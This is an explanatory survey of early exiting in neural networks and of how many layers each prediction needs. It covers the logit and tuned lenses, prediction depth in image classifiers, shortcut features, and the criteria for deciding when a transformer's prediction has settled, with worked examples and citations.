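# Early exiting and how many layers each prediction needs in transformers

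## What does it mean for a transformer to reach a prediction early?

Early exiting methods let a neural network return an answer from an intermediate layer instead of running every layer. They respond to the fact that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, does the same amount of computation for every prediction, however easy. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and writes one token at a time, running every layer for each. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) observes that "the" in the middle of a stock phrase takes the same amount of computation as the final digit of a calculation.

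Some of these predictions are usable well before the last layer, and others keep changing until the end. Engineers hope to skip the layers that don't change the prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, use intermediate predictions to see how an answer forms. The two groups share most of their tools and much of their vocabulary, but they sometimes use the same term for different things.

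### From a token to a prediction

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (1,536 numbers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan tested). The vector then passes through a stack of layers (28 in that model). In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector by itself. Both attention and the feed-forward network compute an update and add it to the vector.

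Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

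The vector has the same dimension at every layer, so the unembedding can be applied before the last one. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers at all. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, predicting "Obama" after "Barack", for example. Every larger transformer has the same direct path from embedding to unembedding, and its layers add to that path's output.

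### The logit lens

Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $F_k$ for the update that layer $k$ adds, $L$ for the number of layers and $W_U$ for the unembedding. The model's final scores, usually called logits, are then

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[\,h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big]\,W_U .$$

The sum holds everything that the remaining layers have yet to add. The logit lens sets it to zero:

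$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[\,h_\ell\,]\,W_U .$$

The method requires no training and uses the model's own normalization and unembedding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives it this way and credits it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who applied it in 2020 to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When decoded layer by layer, GPT-2's predictions converged more or less steadily on the final answer.

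The logit lens replaces the updates from later layers with zero, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If those updates are far from zero on average, the unembedding receives a kind of vector that it never receives when the model runs normally, and the result can be nonsense. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues get no interpretable prediction from the logit lens before layer 21, but a readout with a small trained map for each layer does find one. A failed reading may therefore be due to the readout rather than the layer. The formula also assumes the "pre-LayerNorm" design, which normalizes the input to each layer and leaves the residual stream as a plain sum. Most leading models used that design when Belrose and colleagues wrote.

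When GPT-2 reads a description of GPT-3 that breaks off at "an aut", an early guess at the rest is "oreceptor", which later layers change to the correct "oregressive". A prediction that looks easy to a person can also form late in the network. In another text, the phrase "when people say plasma" appears once and then starts again, stopping just before "plasma". A human reader would fill in the word without thinking, but it becomes GPT-2's top prediction only in the very last layers.

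### Readable, settled and safe to stop

To say that a transformer has "reached" its prediction at some layer can mean three different things, and an invented example keeps them apart. Suppose a six-layer model continues the words "The capital of France is", and the logit lens gives these probabilities:

| After layer | "the" | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | the |
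| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | the |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Paris |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Lyon |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.14 | Paris |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.04 | Paris |

The start of the table follows a pattern that *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports for real models, in which early layers rank frequent tokens highest and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

The answer becomes readable at layer 3, where "Paris" is first the top token. The top token changes to "Lyon" at layer 4, then is "Paris" from layer 5 onwards, so layer 5 is the settling layer. The settling layer depends on the criterion, and would be layer 6 if the probability of "Paris" had to be within 0.05 of its final value.

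Both of these judgements require the whole table. A running model has only the rows it has computed so far, and after each one it must either stop or go on. Suppose it stops as soon as any token's probability exceeds 0.55. It then stops after layer 1 and outputs the wrong word, "the". With a threshold of 0.75, it stops after layer 5 with the right word and saves one layer. With 0.95, it never stops early. The rows computed so far don't determine whether later rows will agree, so a running system needs an exit rule, which is a test of confidence it can apply before the final layer.

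*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) used an oracle exit to estimate how much computation a perfect rule might save. An eight-layer model that summarizes news articles stopped, for each token, at the earliest layer whose top choice matched that of the full model. It needed 1.53 layers per token on average, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, against 38.32 for the full model. No running system can use this rule, because checking for a match requires the output of the last layer. The oracle also measures when a prediction becomes readable rather than when it settles. In the table above, it would stop at layer 3, before "Lyon" appears. The model was also trained to make good predictions at every layer, so one should not expect an average of 1.53 out of eight layers from a model without such training.

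The usual standard for a safe early exit is fidelity, which means agreement with what the full model would have written, though the full model may itself be wrong. High fidelity on individual tokens also doesn't guarantee that a whole answer will still be correct. Kaplan gave three models sixty arithmetic word problems each, and each model answered all sixty correctly when run in full. With early exits, in the configuration that had scored highest on fidelity, they each answered between 10 and 28 correctly.

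Checking whether a model can exit early also takes computation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one pass through the unembedding takes about as much computation as five layers, so a system that computed a prediction after every layer would use far more computation than it saved. Researchers who use the logit lens to study a model can ignore this extra computation because they run all the layers anyway.

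*A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) adds a small exit head at every fifth layer. When the model exits, the token's residual stream passes unchanged through the remaining layers to the unembedding, so the later updates are actually zero, as in the logit lens formula. The difficulty is that later tokens may need to attend to states that the skipped layers never computed.

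### From image classifiers to generated text

Exits of this kind came to language models from computer vision. BranchyNet, a design first published in 2016, adds small classifiers to an image network as side branches (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017). When an image reaches the first branch, the classifier assigns probabilities to the possible labels. The system then computes the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one label is much more probable than the rest. If the entropy is below a threshold, the system returns that label and stops. Otherwise the image continues to the next exit.

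The share of images that exited early varied widely with the network and the task. With LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of test images exited at the first branch, and the average time per image on an ordinary processor fell from 3.37 to 0.62 milliseconds with no loss of accuracy. With a 110-layer ResNet on small colour photographs, 41% exited at a branch that starts after the second layer, while 45% ran through the whole network. The average time per image fell from 137 to 74 milliseconds, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

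*DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied early exiting to BERT, a transformer that processes a whole text at once and can classify it after some further training. It added a classifier after each of BERT's layers and kept BranchyNet's entropy test. This reduced running time by up to about 40% with little loss of quality, but the saving again depended heavily on the task. For the same loss of 0.6 points of accuracy, the saving was 40% when BERT judged whether a film review was positive and only 11% when it judged whether one sentence follows from another.

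A classifier can stop work on an input once it exits, but a model that generates text has to decide when to exit for every token, and each decision affects what comes later. Elbayad, Gu and colleagues applied early exits to machine translation in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019), some months before DeeBERT. They attached an output classifier to each of the layers that write the translation, and compared choosing one exit per sentence with choosing one per token. On German to English, their approach matched a well-tuned standard model while using less than a quarter of those layers. Schuster and colleagues later extended per-token exits to summarization and question answering, and added a statistical guarantee on the quality of the complete output. All these systems required special training of the exits, the network or both. *TIDE* (2026) fits exits to already trained language models without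 modifying the models.

A high exit rate does not necessarily mean a large speedup. *TIDE* reports that 99% of generated tokens exit early, but that throughput, the amount of text processed per second, rises by at most 8.1%. An exit rate counts a token that leaves one layer before the end the same as one that leaves after the first layer. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, also notes that when a server processes many requests together, letting each token stop at its own depth can create bottlenecks that lower throughput. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) sensibly concludes that accuracy alone cannot support a claim of saved computation, and that the evidence must include the layers actually run, the arithmetic performed, or the time taken.

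### Other uses of "early exit" and "overthinking"

Belrose and colleagues call the logit lens an "early exiting" technique, although the model they study runs every layer. In the chapters that follow, "readout" means taking a prediction from an intermediate layer, and "early exit" means that the model skips layers.

A larger source of confusion is recent work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. There, "early exit" usually means cutting the written text short, and every token the model does write can still go through every layer. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model for a trial answer at words such as "Wait", where a model tends to start a new line of thought. If the model's confidence in the trial answer exceeds 0.95, the reasoning ends there. Otherwise, the system discards the answer and the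 model continues reasoning. Across ten benchmarks and eleven models, this shortened the chains by between 19% and 80% on average and slightly raised accuracy.

"Overthinking" likewise has two meanings. In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018), a study of image classifiers, a network overthinks an input when one of its internal predictions is already correct before the final layer. The remaining layers are then wasted, and the effect is destructive if they change the correct answer to a wrong one. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) uses the word for reasoning models whose performance first improves as the chain of thought grows, then deteriorates beyond a certain length. The first meaning concerns the layers used to compute a single prediction, while the second concerns the number of tokens written. A model could easily have either problem without the other, so evidence about one may not apply to the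 other.

A reader cannot always tell from a paper's method which sense it intends. *BLADE* (2026) examines the hidden states of selected layers, as a layer-exit system might, but uses them to judge whether the reasoning written so far is enough to support a correct answer. *LiteStage* (2025) skips layers and also uses a "generation early exit", which ends the text once the model's confidence in its tokens drops below a threshold. Yang and colleagues stop the text when confidence is high, so "early exit" can refer to opposite rules even when it means ending the text early.

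## Do harder examples need more layers?

Systems with exits, such as BranchyNet, assume that easy inputs need fewer layers than hard ones. Exit rates are poor evidence for this because they also depend on the threshold the engineer picks and on how well the side branches work. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) proposed a measure that needs no exits, called prediction depth. It is the layer at which an ordinary trained image classifier's prediction for an image settles. The paper's networks were not transformers, but other researchers have since applied the idea to them.

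### Measuring prediction depth

At every layer the network represents an image as a vector, its embedding. Baldock and colleagues store the embeddings of all the training images at that layer. To read the layer for a given image, they find the 30 training images with the closest embeddings and take the most common label among them. This is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and its vote shows which labelled images the network has grouped the new one with so far. They place one at the raw input, one after each main stage of the network and one after the final softmax. If $v_k(x)$ is the vote at position $k$ for image $x$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class that the full network outputs, the prediction depth is

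$$d(x) = \min\{\ell : v_k(x) = \hat{y}(x) \ \text{for every } k \ge \ell\}.$$

An image has depth 0 if even the vote on its raw pixels agrees with the network, and so do all the later votes.

Suppose a small invented network with four layers classifies a photograph of a cat on a lawn, and the 30 neighbours vote as follows:

| Position | Cat | Dog | Frog | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 6 | 7 | 17 | frog |
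| 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | frog |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 3 | cat |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 1 | dog |
| 4 | 19 | 11 | 0 | cat |
| 5 (softmax) | 29 | 1 | 0 | cat |

The network outputs "cat". That class first wins at position 2 but loses to "dog" at position 3, so the prediction depth is 4. The depth doesn't depend on the size of the majority or on the true label, so it would still be 4 if the animal were really a dog and the network were wrong.

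The depth counts positions where the researchers placed a classifier, so a depth of 4 in one architecture isn't equivalent to a depth of 4 in another. In VGG16, a convolutional network, the largest possible depth is 14.

### What goes with a late prediction

Baldock and colleagues used four datasets: Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They tested three architectures, the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG16 and an MLP, which is a plain stack of fully connected layers. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 250 networks, each time holding out a different random tenth of the data. Every image therefore has one depth from the networks that trained on it and another from those that didn't.

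Average depth is lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, much as a person might rank them by difficulty. Images that settle at the input tend to be typical of their class, while those that settle at the softmax are often confusing or mislabeled. An image's depth is also similar from one training run to the next. Depths agree more closely between ResNet18 and VGG16 than between VGG16 and the MLP, possibly because the first two are both convolutional. So depth depends on both the image and the kind of network, and different images may be difficult for a different kind of network.

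Networks are more likely to classify a held-out image correctly when its depth is low, but depth is more directly related to agreement between networks than to accuracy. For each image, the researchers found the class that most of the networks chose and the share that chose it. Depth sets a linear lower bound on this share. Nearly all the networks agree on an image that settles early, but they may or may not agree on one that settles late. When the majority is wrong about an image with a low depth, the networks tend to make the same mistake. An image's depth in a single network also helps predict how much 24 others, trained from different random starting points, will agree on it.

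The network also tends to learn images with a low depth sooner, meaning that its answer for them stops changing earlier in training. In one experiment, the researchers replaced 40% of the CIFAR10 labels with random ones. The network at first classified many of the affected images by their original labels and only later learned the false ones. In the trained network, the nearest-neighbour votes similarly shifted from the original labels in the early layers to the false ones in the late layers.

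Images that settle late also tend to have small margins, meaning they lie close to a boundary between classes. The output margin is the gap between the two highest class scores, and the input margin is the smallest change to the image that would change the answer. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the log of the output margin and −0.69 with the log of the input margin.

The researchers then changed the margin to see whether depth would change too. They trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer with a tiny learning rate, all the training images in every step, and a loss that stops adjusting the network for an image once the answer is right. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the network separated the two classes only in its last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, and the researchers acknowledge that many unknown factors may have contributed.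 Still, the images and architecture were the same as in ordinary training, so the training method can cause the prediction for an image to settle in a later layer.

### One image, two depths

The depth of a held-out image reflects how hard it is for the network to arrive at some answer. The depth of a training image reflects how hard it is to connect that image with others that have the same label. The two can differ greatly, and Baldock and colleagues use the extremes to separate four cases, which they illustrate with CIFAR10 birds:

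| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Kind of example | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue background |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs, rare sub-groups |

The flying birds are strong evidence against reading a low depth as "easy". When they are held out of training, the network mistakes them for aeroplanes, so it settles on its answer early and is nearly always wrong. The same happens with mislabelled images, because a picture of a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat.

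The ostriches are misclassified in a different way. Early layers group images of this kind with their true class, but later layers move them to another, which is a case of destructive overthinking. ResNet18 correctly classified 25% of the 100 CIFAR10 images closest to this extreme, while the nearest-neighbour vote at layer 4 was right for 98%. This difference would be hard to exploit, because picking out those 100 images required depths from networks that had trained on each image with its correct label, and that information isn't available for a new image.

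### Early answers from shortcuts

Researchers also measure a dataset's difficulty by averaging the depth over all its examples. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) does this, and mentions methods that try to lower the depth during training so that a network will do better on new data. Baldock and colleagues explicitly do not claim that lowering the depth is enough for good accuracy.

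Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, studied spurious features, which correlate with the correct label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. They trained one VGG16 network to recognize ten handwritten Japanese characters, and another on the same images with a white patch added to each, in a position that indicated the class. The average depth was 5.25 without the patches and 1.06 with them. When tested on images without patches, the network trained without them was right about 98% of the time, and the network trained with them only about 8%, which is no better than guessing. The patches had made the images very easy to classify, but the network trained with them hadn't learned to recognize the characters.

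A shortcut doesn't always do this much damage. In another experiment, the researchers stacked two pictures and trained ResNet18 to assign the pair to one of two classes. Each picture predicted the class perfectly during training. After training, they blanked out the top one. With a CIFAR10 photograph (average depth 6.8) on top and an item of clothing (3.9) below, the network was still right 99% of the time. With a handwritten digit (2.2) on top, accuracy fell to 51%, roughly chance. The network had relied on whichever picture was easier for it. When the two depths were closer, at 1.1 and 2.2, accuracy averaged 69% and varied widely over four runs. The researchers suggest that which picture the network relies on then depends on its random starting point.

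The same problem can arise in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a sign that someone has already diagnosed the condition. Murali and colleagues trained a 121-layer network to detect collapsed lungs and found that its predictions for a surprising number of images settled in the first layers. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. The peak in predictions settling early was already visible after one pass through the training data.

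Here the researchers interpreted the depth in light of the task's known difficulty, rather than inferring difficulty from depth. Radiologists find collapsed lungs hard to detect, so an answer in the first few layers is a reason for suspicion. The depth can't show what the network has picked up on, so the researchers used heat maps of the images to find out. Someone who didn't know that the task was hard might well conclude from the same depths that it was easy.

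Predictions that settle at later layers can even be a sign of improvement. Murali and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish cows from birds on photographs where most cows stood on grass and most birds were on water. The predictions for many images settled at the first layer, and the network got only 59.9% right when the backgrounds were swapped. With a balanced training set, predictions settled later and accuracy on the swapped backgrounds rose to 80.2%.

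Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, studied images for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a land bird photographed over water. They trained ResNet-18 for one pass through the data and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. The early classifiers got nearly all of these images wrong, and were more confident about them than about their other mistakes. The error was much lower by the final layer, so later layers corrected many of the early wrong answers. A system that stopped whenever an early classifier was confident could return those wrong answers.

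### Images that people find easy

If prediction depth measured difficulty in the everyday sense, it should be low for images that people agree about. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) tests this with CIFAR-10H, which has 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. It measures human difficulty by how often people disagreed with the official label, and computes prediction depths in a VGG16 with 89.93% accuracy. It also checks how often an image's nearest neighbours in raw pixels have a different label.

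The three measures often give different results. People easily recognise a truck without its cabin, but the network classifies it as a ship at a very early layer. Other images are easy for people and typical in their pixels, but the network's predictions for them settle only in the later layers, often because the picture has a cluttered background or contains text. For some photographs of aeroplanes, the neighbouring images suggest that the network treats the vapour trail as part of a bird or as a branch. Some images are hard for people, but the network classifies them correctly in early layers because the training set happens to contain something very similar.

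Meng and colleagues present these as case studies and don't report an overall correlation between depth and human disagreement. The examples show that a prediction can need many layers even when people agree, or few even when they disagree, but they don't show how often either happens.

### Using layers and needing them

The choice of readout can change the result. Baldock and colleagues found that the accuracy of their nearest-neighbour classifiers barely changed with 3, 10 or 30 neighbours. But logistic regression, which fits a linear boundary between classes, separated the whole CIFAR10 training set after VGG16's first convolution. With that readout, almost every training image would settle at the first convolution, so depth could not be used to tell which ones are hard. They chose nearest neighbours partly because its accuracy improves more gradually through the network.

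A network may also use more layers on an example than the example needs. Prediction depth describes one trained network, and a shallower network might have learned to classify the same image. Baldock and colleagues considered testing this more directly by training networks of many depths without a given image and finding the shallowest that classifies it correctly. They rejected this because it would take too much computation, and noted that changing the number of layers can reverse which of two images is harder.

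Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, come closer to measuring need by checking what is lost when a model stops early. They studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows supplied as context. Its own output stage takes a weighted vote among the labelled rows, much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and can be applied after any of the 24 layers. Across 272 datasets, 72% of predictions reached their final class early and kept it.

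On average, predictions settled in later layers on datasets where the model's final accuracy, adjusted for guessing, was low. This is partly circular, since the model's own errors define which datasets count as hard. Gong and colleagues also measure ambiguity without using the model. For each row, they divide the distance to the nearest row of another class by the distance to the nearest row of the same class, so a low ratio means an ambiguous row. The median ratio was 1.52 for predictions that settled early and 0.81 for those that changed repeatedly.

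Accuracy rose more between layer 9 and layer 23 on ambiguous rows than on clear ones. Yet the later layers were less likely to correct an error made at layer 9 if the row was ambiguous. Both can be true because ambiguous rows started with more errors, so correcting a smaller share of them could still raise accuracy more. Datasets whose predictions settled later also lost more accuracy when the researchers stopped the model at layer 13.

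These results are the best support here for the idea that harder inputs benefit from more layers, although the average benefit was modest. With a separate readout fitted to each layer, accuracy on 72 of the datasets rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23. In language models, late settling is usually only weakly correlated with wrong answers. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) found that 97% of its correlations across five models were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

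## How can one tell that a prediction has settled?

The settling layer depends on how researchers define agreement with the final prediction. Agreement can mean the same top token, similar probabilities or a similar residual stream. Papers use many names for this layer, including prediction depth, saturation layer, settling depth and, in work on human reading, resolution depth. Readers can't tell from the name alone which criterion or readout the researchers used.

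### Comparing each layer with the last

Let $p_\ell$ be the probabilities that a readout gives after layer $\ell$, $p_L$ the final probabilities, and $t_\ell$ the top token at layer $\ell$. Saturation looks only at the top token:

$$s = \min\{\ell : t_k = t_L \ \text{for every } k \ge \ell\}.$$

This measure has the same form as prediction depth in image classifiers, but uses a lens instead of a nearest-neighbour vote. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends it to lower places in the ranking. The $k$-th token saturates at the layer from which the same token holds place $k$ at every later layer. In one of the paper's examples from the 48-layer GPT2-XL, "toy" takes first place for good at layer 44, "ball" second at layer 45 and "ribbon" third at layer 46. A system that always writes the top token could stop at layer 44, but one that chooses at random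 among the most likely tokens might behave differently if it stopped there.

Their experiments leave out tokens whose top choice settles in the last 15% of the layers, because too few layers would remain to study. That makes sense for their question, but the average settling layer of the remaining tokens would be too early to represent all tokens.

Saturation also ignores how probable the top token is. A divergence compares the whole distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

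$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_v p_L(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the average of the two distributions and their entropies $H$:

$$D_\ell = H\Big(\frac{p_L + p_\ell}{2}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_\ell).$$

It never exceeds 1 bit, which is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A threshold of 0.5 is therefore half the maximum in bits but 72% of it in nats, so papers should state the unit along with the threshold.

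Comparing top tokens and measuring divergence can give different answers about whether a prediction has settled. Suppose the final layer gives "dog" a probability of 1, while an earlier layer gives it 0.2 and eight other tokens 0.1 each. "Dog" is the top token in both layers, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is 0.61 bits (and the KL divergence is 2.32 bits). If an early layer instead gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the final layer reverses these probabilities, the top token changes but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.03 bits.

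A rank criterion follows the final top token through the earlier rankings. If $r_\ell$ is its rank at layer $\ell$, the prediction counts as settled when $r_\ell \le k$, for some chosen $k$ such as 1 or 10. Here one must also say whether the first crossing is enough or whether the rank has to stay within the limit:

$$\text{first} = \min\{\ell : r_\ell \le k\}, \qquad \text{lasting} = \min\{\ell : r_j \le k \ \text{for every } j \ge \ell\}.$$

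With $k = 1$, the lasting crossing is saturation, and the first crossing is the oracle exit that Schuster and colleagues used for summarization.

One can also skip the vocabulary and compare residual streams directly, for example by the cosine of the angle between $h_\ell$ and $h_L$. A common variant compares $h_\ell$ with $h_{\ell-1}$ instead, on the theory that a vector has settled once it stops changing. A running model could use this variant because it doesn't need the final layer, but it works badly. Kaplan measured how well the similarity of adjacent layers predicts whether an early token would be acceptable to the full model, and found rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11. Tokens he picked by this similarity were no better than tokens picked by chance. This isn't so surprising, because a small change to the vector can swap two nearly tied tokens, while a large change can leave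 the ranking as it was.

### One token, three settling layers

In the following invented example, an eight-layer model predicts "dog". The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, from the final layer, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Layer | Top token | Rank of "dog" | Divergence | Lowest divergence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | a | 12 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | dog | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
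| 4 | cat | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | dog | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | dog | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | dog | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the criterion, this prediction settles at layer 3, 5 or 6. The divergence first falls below 0.5 at layer 3, but it rises again and stays below 0.5 only from layer 6. The top token is "dog" at layer 3, "cat" at layer 4, and "dog" again from layer 5 on, so it saturates at layer 5. If "dog" only has to be among the top ten tokens, it qualifies from layer 3 on, so a loose rank threshold misses the change to "cat".

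The last column matters because of a rule in recent work on reasoning models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, count "deep-thinking tokens", which settle only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. To enforce what they call a strict notion of settling, they replace the divergence at each layer with the lowest value up to that layer, then take the first layer where this running minimum is within the threshold $g$:

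$$\bar{D}_\ell = \min_{j \le \ell} D_j, \qquad c = \min\{\ell : \bar{D}_\ell \le g\}.$$

But the running minimum reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself, and it can't rise after that. The rule therefore finds the first crossing, $\min\{\ell : D_\ell \le g\}$. In the table, the running minimum stays at 0.4 through layers 4 and 5, while the actual divergence is 0.6. The lasting crossing is the first layer where the highest divergence from that layer to the end, $\max_{j \ge \ell} D_j$, is within the threshold. In the table, these maxima are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which gives layer 6.

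The difference affects which tokens count as deep. In a 36-layer model, Chen and colleagues' deep region begins at layer 31. A prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away, and returns at layer 33 would count as settled at layer 10, even though the measure is supposed to detect such late revisions. The first crossing can't come after the lasting one, so the rule can only undercount deep tokens. Chen and colleagues' finding that answers with more deep-thinking tokens tend to be more accurate therefore applies to tokens whose first crossing comes late.

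First crossings are often temporary. *Darkness Visible* (2026) follows 204,800 tokens through a 12-layer language model with a trained readout, and lists the share for which the correct next token first ranks top at each layer. These shares add up to about 47%, but the final layer is right for only 39%. So for about 8% of the tokens, the correct answer ranked top at some layer but not at the final one, which is about one in six of the tokens for which it ever ranked top. These figures track the actual next token rather than the model's own final choice, so they don't measure how often settled-looking predictions change, but they do suggest that the choice between first and lasting crossings will affect many tokens.

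### What the logit lens misses

Any criterion that uses intermediate predictions also depends on the readout, and the logit lens can miss an answer that is already present.

Belrose and colleagues found that in the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returns the input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers. The next token is seldom the same as the input token, so predictions in these models would appear to settle late regardless of what the layers had computed.

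The logit lens is also biased towards some words over others. The researchers averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over a large sample of text, at an intermediate layer and at the final layer, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from the same family but of very different sizes, was 0.0068 bits. If a readout gives a word too little probability at every layer except the last, predictions of that word will tend to settle late in every context.

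One cause is that different layers represent information differently. A few dimensions of the residual stream vary far more than the rest, and these dimensions aren't the same at every layer. Even without them, the way the vectors vary changes gradually with depth, and often changes sharply at the final layer.

### Training a lens

The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

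$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the layer's representation into the one that the unembedding takes as input. Belrose and colleagues start with a matrix and vector that change nothing, so the untrained lens is the same as the logit lens. They then train both to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output, while keeping the model fixed. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 66 million tokens in all. The target is the model's final distribution rather than the true next word, so the training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that are absent from the model.

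The researchers tested the lenses on a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity, meaning they gave more probability to the actual text. A lens trained for one layer usually performed only modestly worse on neighbouring layers, which is expected if representations change gradually.

Another of their experiments shows how much the readout can affect settling layers. They gave Pythia 12B a range of multiple-choice tasks and measured each question's prediction depth with both lenses, using saturation as the criterion. They also checked 143 versions of the model saved during training to find when its answer to each question had stopped changing. Baldock and colleagues had found that images with a low prediction depth are learned sooner, so the same might be true of questions that settle in early layers.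 With the tuned lens, prediction depth correlated positively with how late in training the answer stopped changing on all eleven tasks reported, and the correlation was stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.555 | 0.292 |
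| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

On QQP and QNLI, a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that questions learned later settle at earlier layers. Both columns use the same model, questions and criterion. The logit lens gave the stronger correlation on three tasks, including RTE, so the tuned lens isn't better on every dataset.

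Later comparisons are also mixed. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the vectors that language models receive for parts of an image. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points above the logit lens for one pair of language and vision models, and below it for the other three pairs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in an exploratory check with 100 prompts, and found no sign that this had much effect on its results. In *Darkness Visible*, accuracy rises through the layers similarly with both lenses, although the tuned lens is 5 to 8 points ahead at most layers before the last few. Changing the lens may well change the layer at which an individual token settles without changing a conclusion about the general shape of the curve.

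### How much the fitted matrix contributes

Kaplan compared increasingly flexible readouts at layer 12 of the 24-layer model Qwen2.5-0.5B. He counted an early token as acceptable if it fell within the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This is more lenient than saturation, because the early token doesn't have to be the full model's top choice.

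| Readout at layer 12 | Acceptance, by type of text |
|---|---|
| Unembedding applied directly | 0.003–0.014 |
| Rotation | 0.05–0.10 |
| Rotation and one scale factor | 0.35–0.47 |
| Unrestricted fitted matrix | 0.61–0.78 |

Halfway through the network, a direct reading would suggest that the model had almost no information about the next token, but a fitted matrix gives an acceptable token most of the time. The scale factor of 10.4 compensates for vectors being smaller at layer 12 than at the end. Multiplying a vector by a constant can't by itself change which token ranks first, so the scaling presumably helps because the readout also adds a fixed offset, which would otherwise outweigh the smaller vector.

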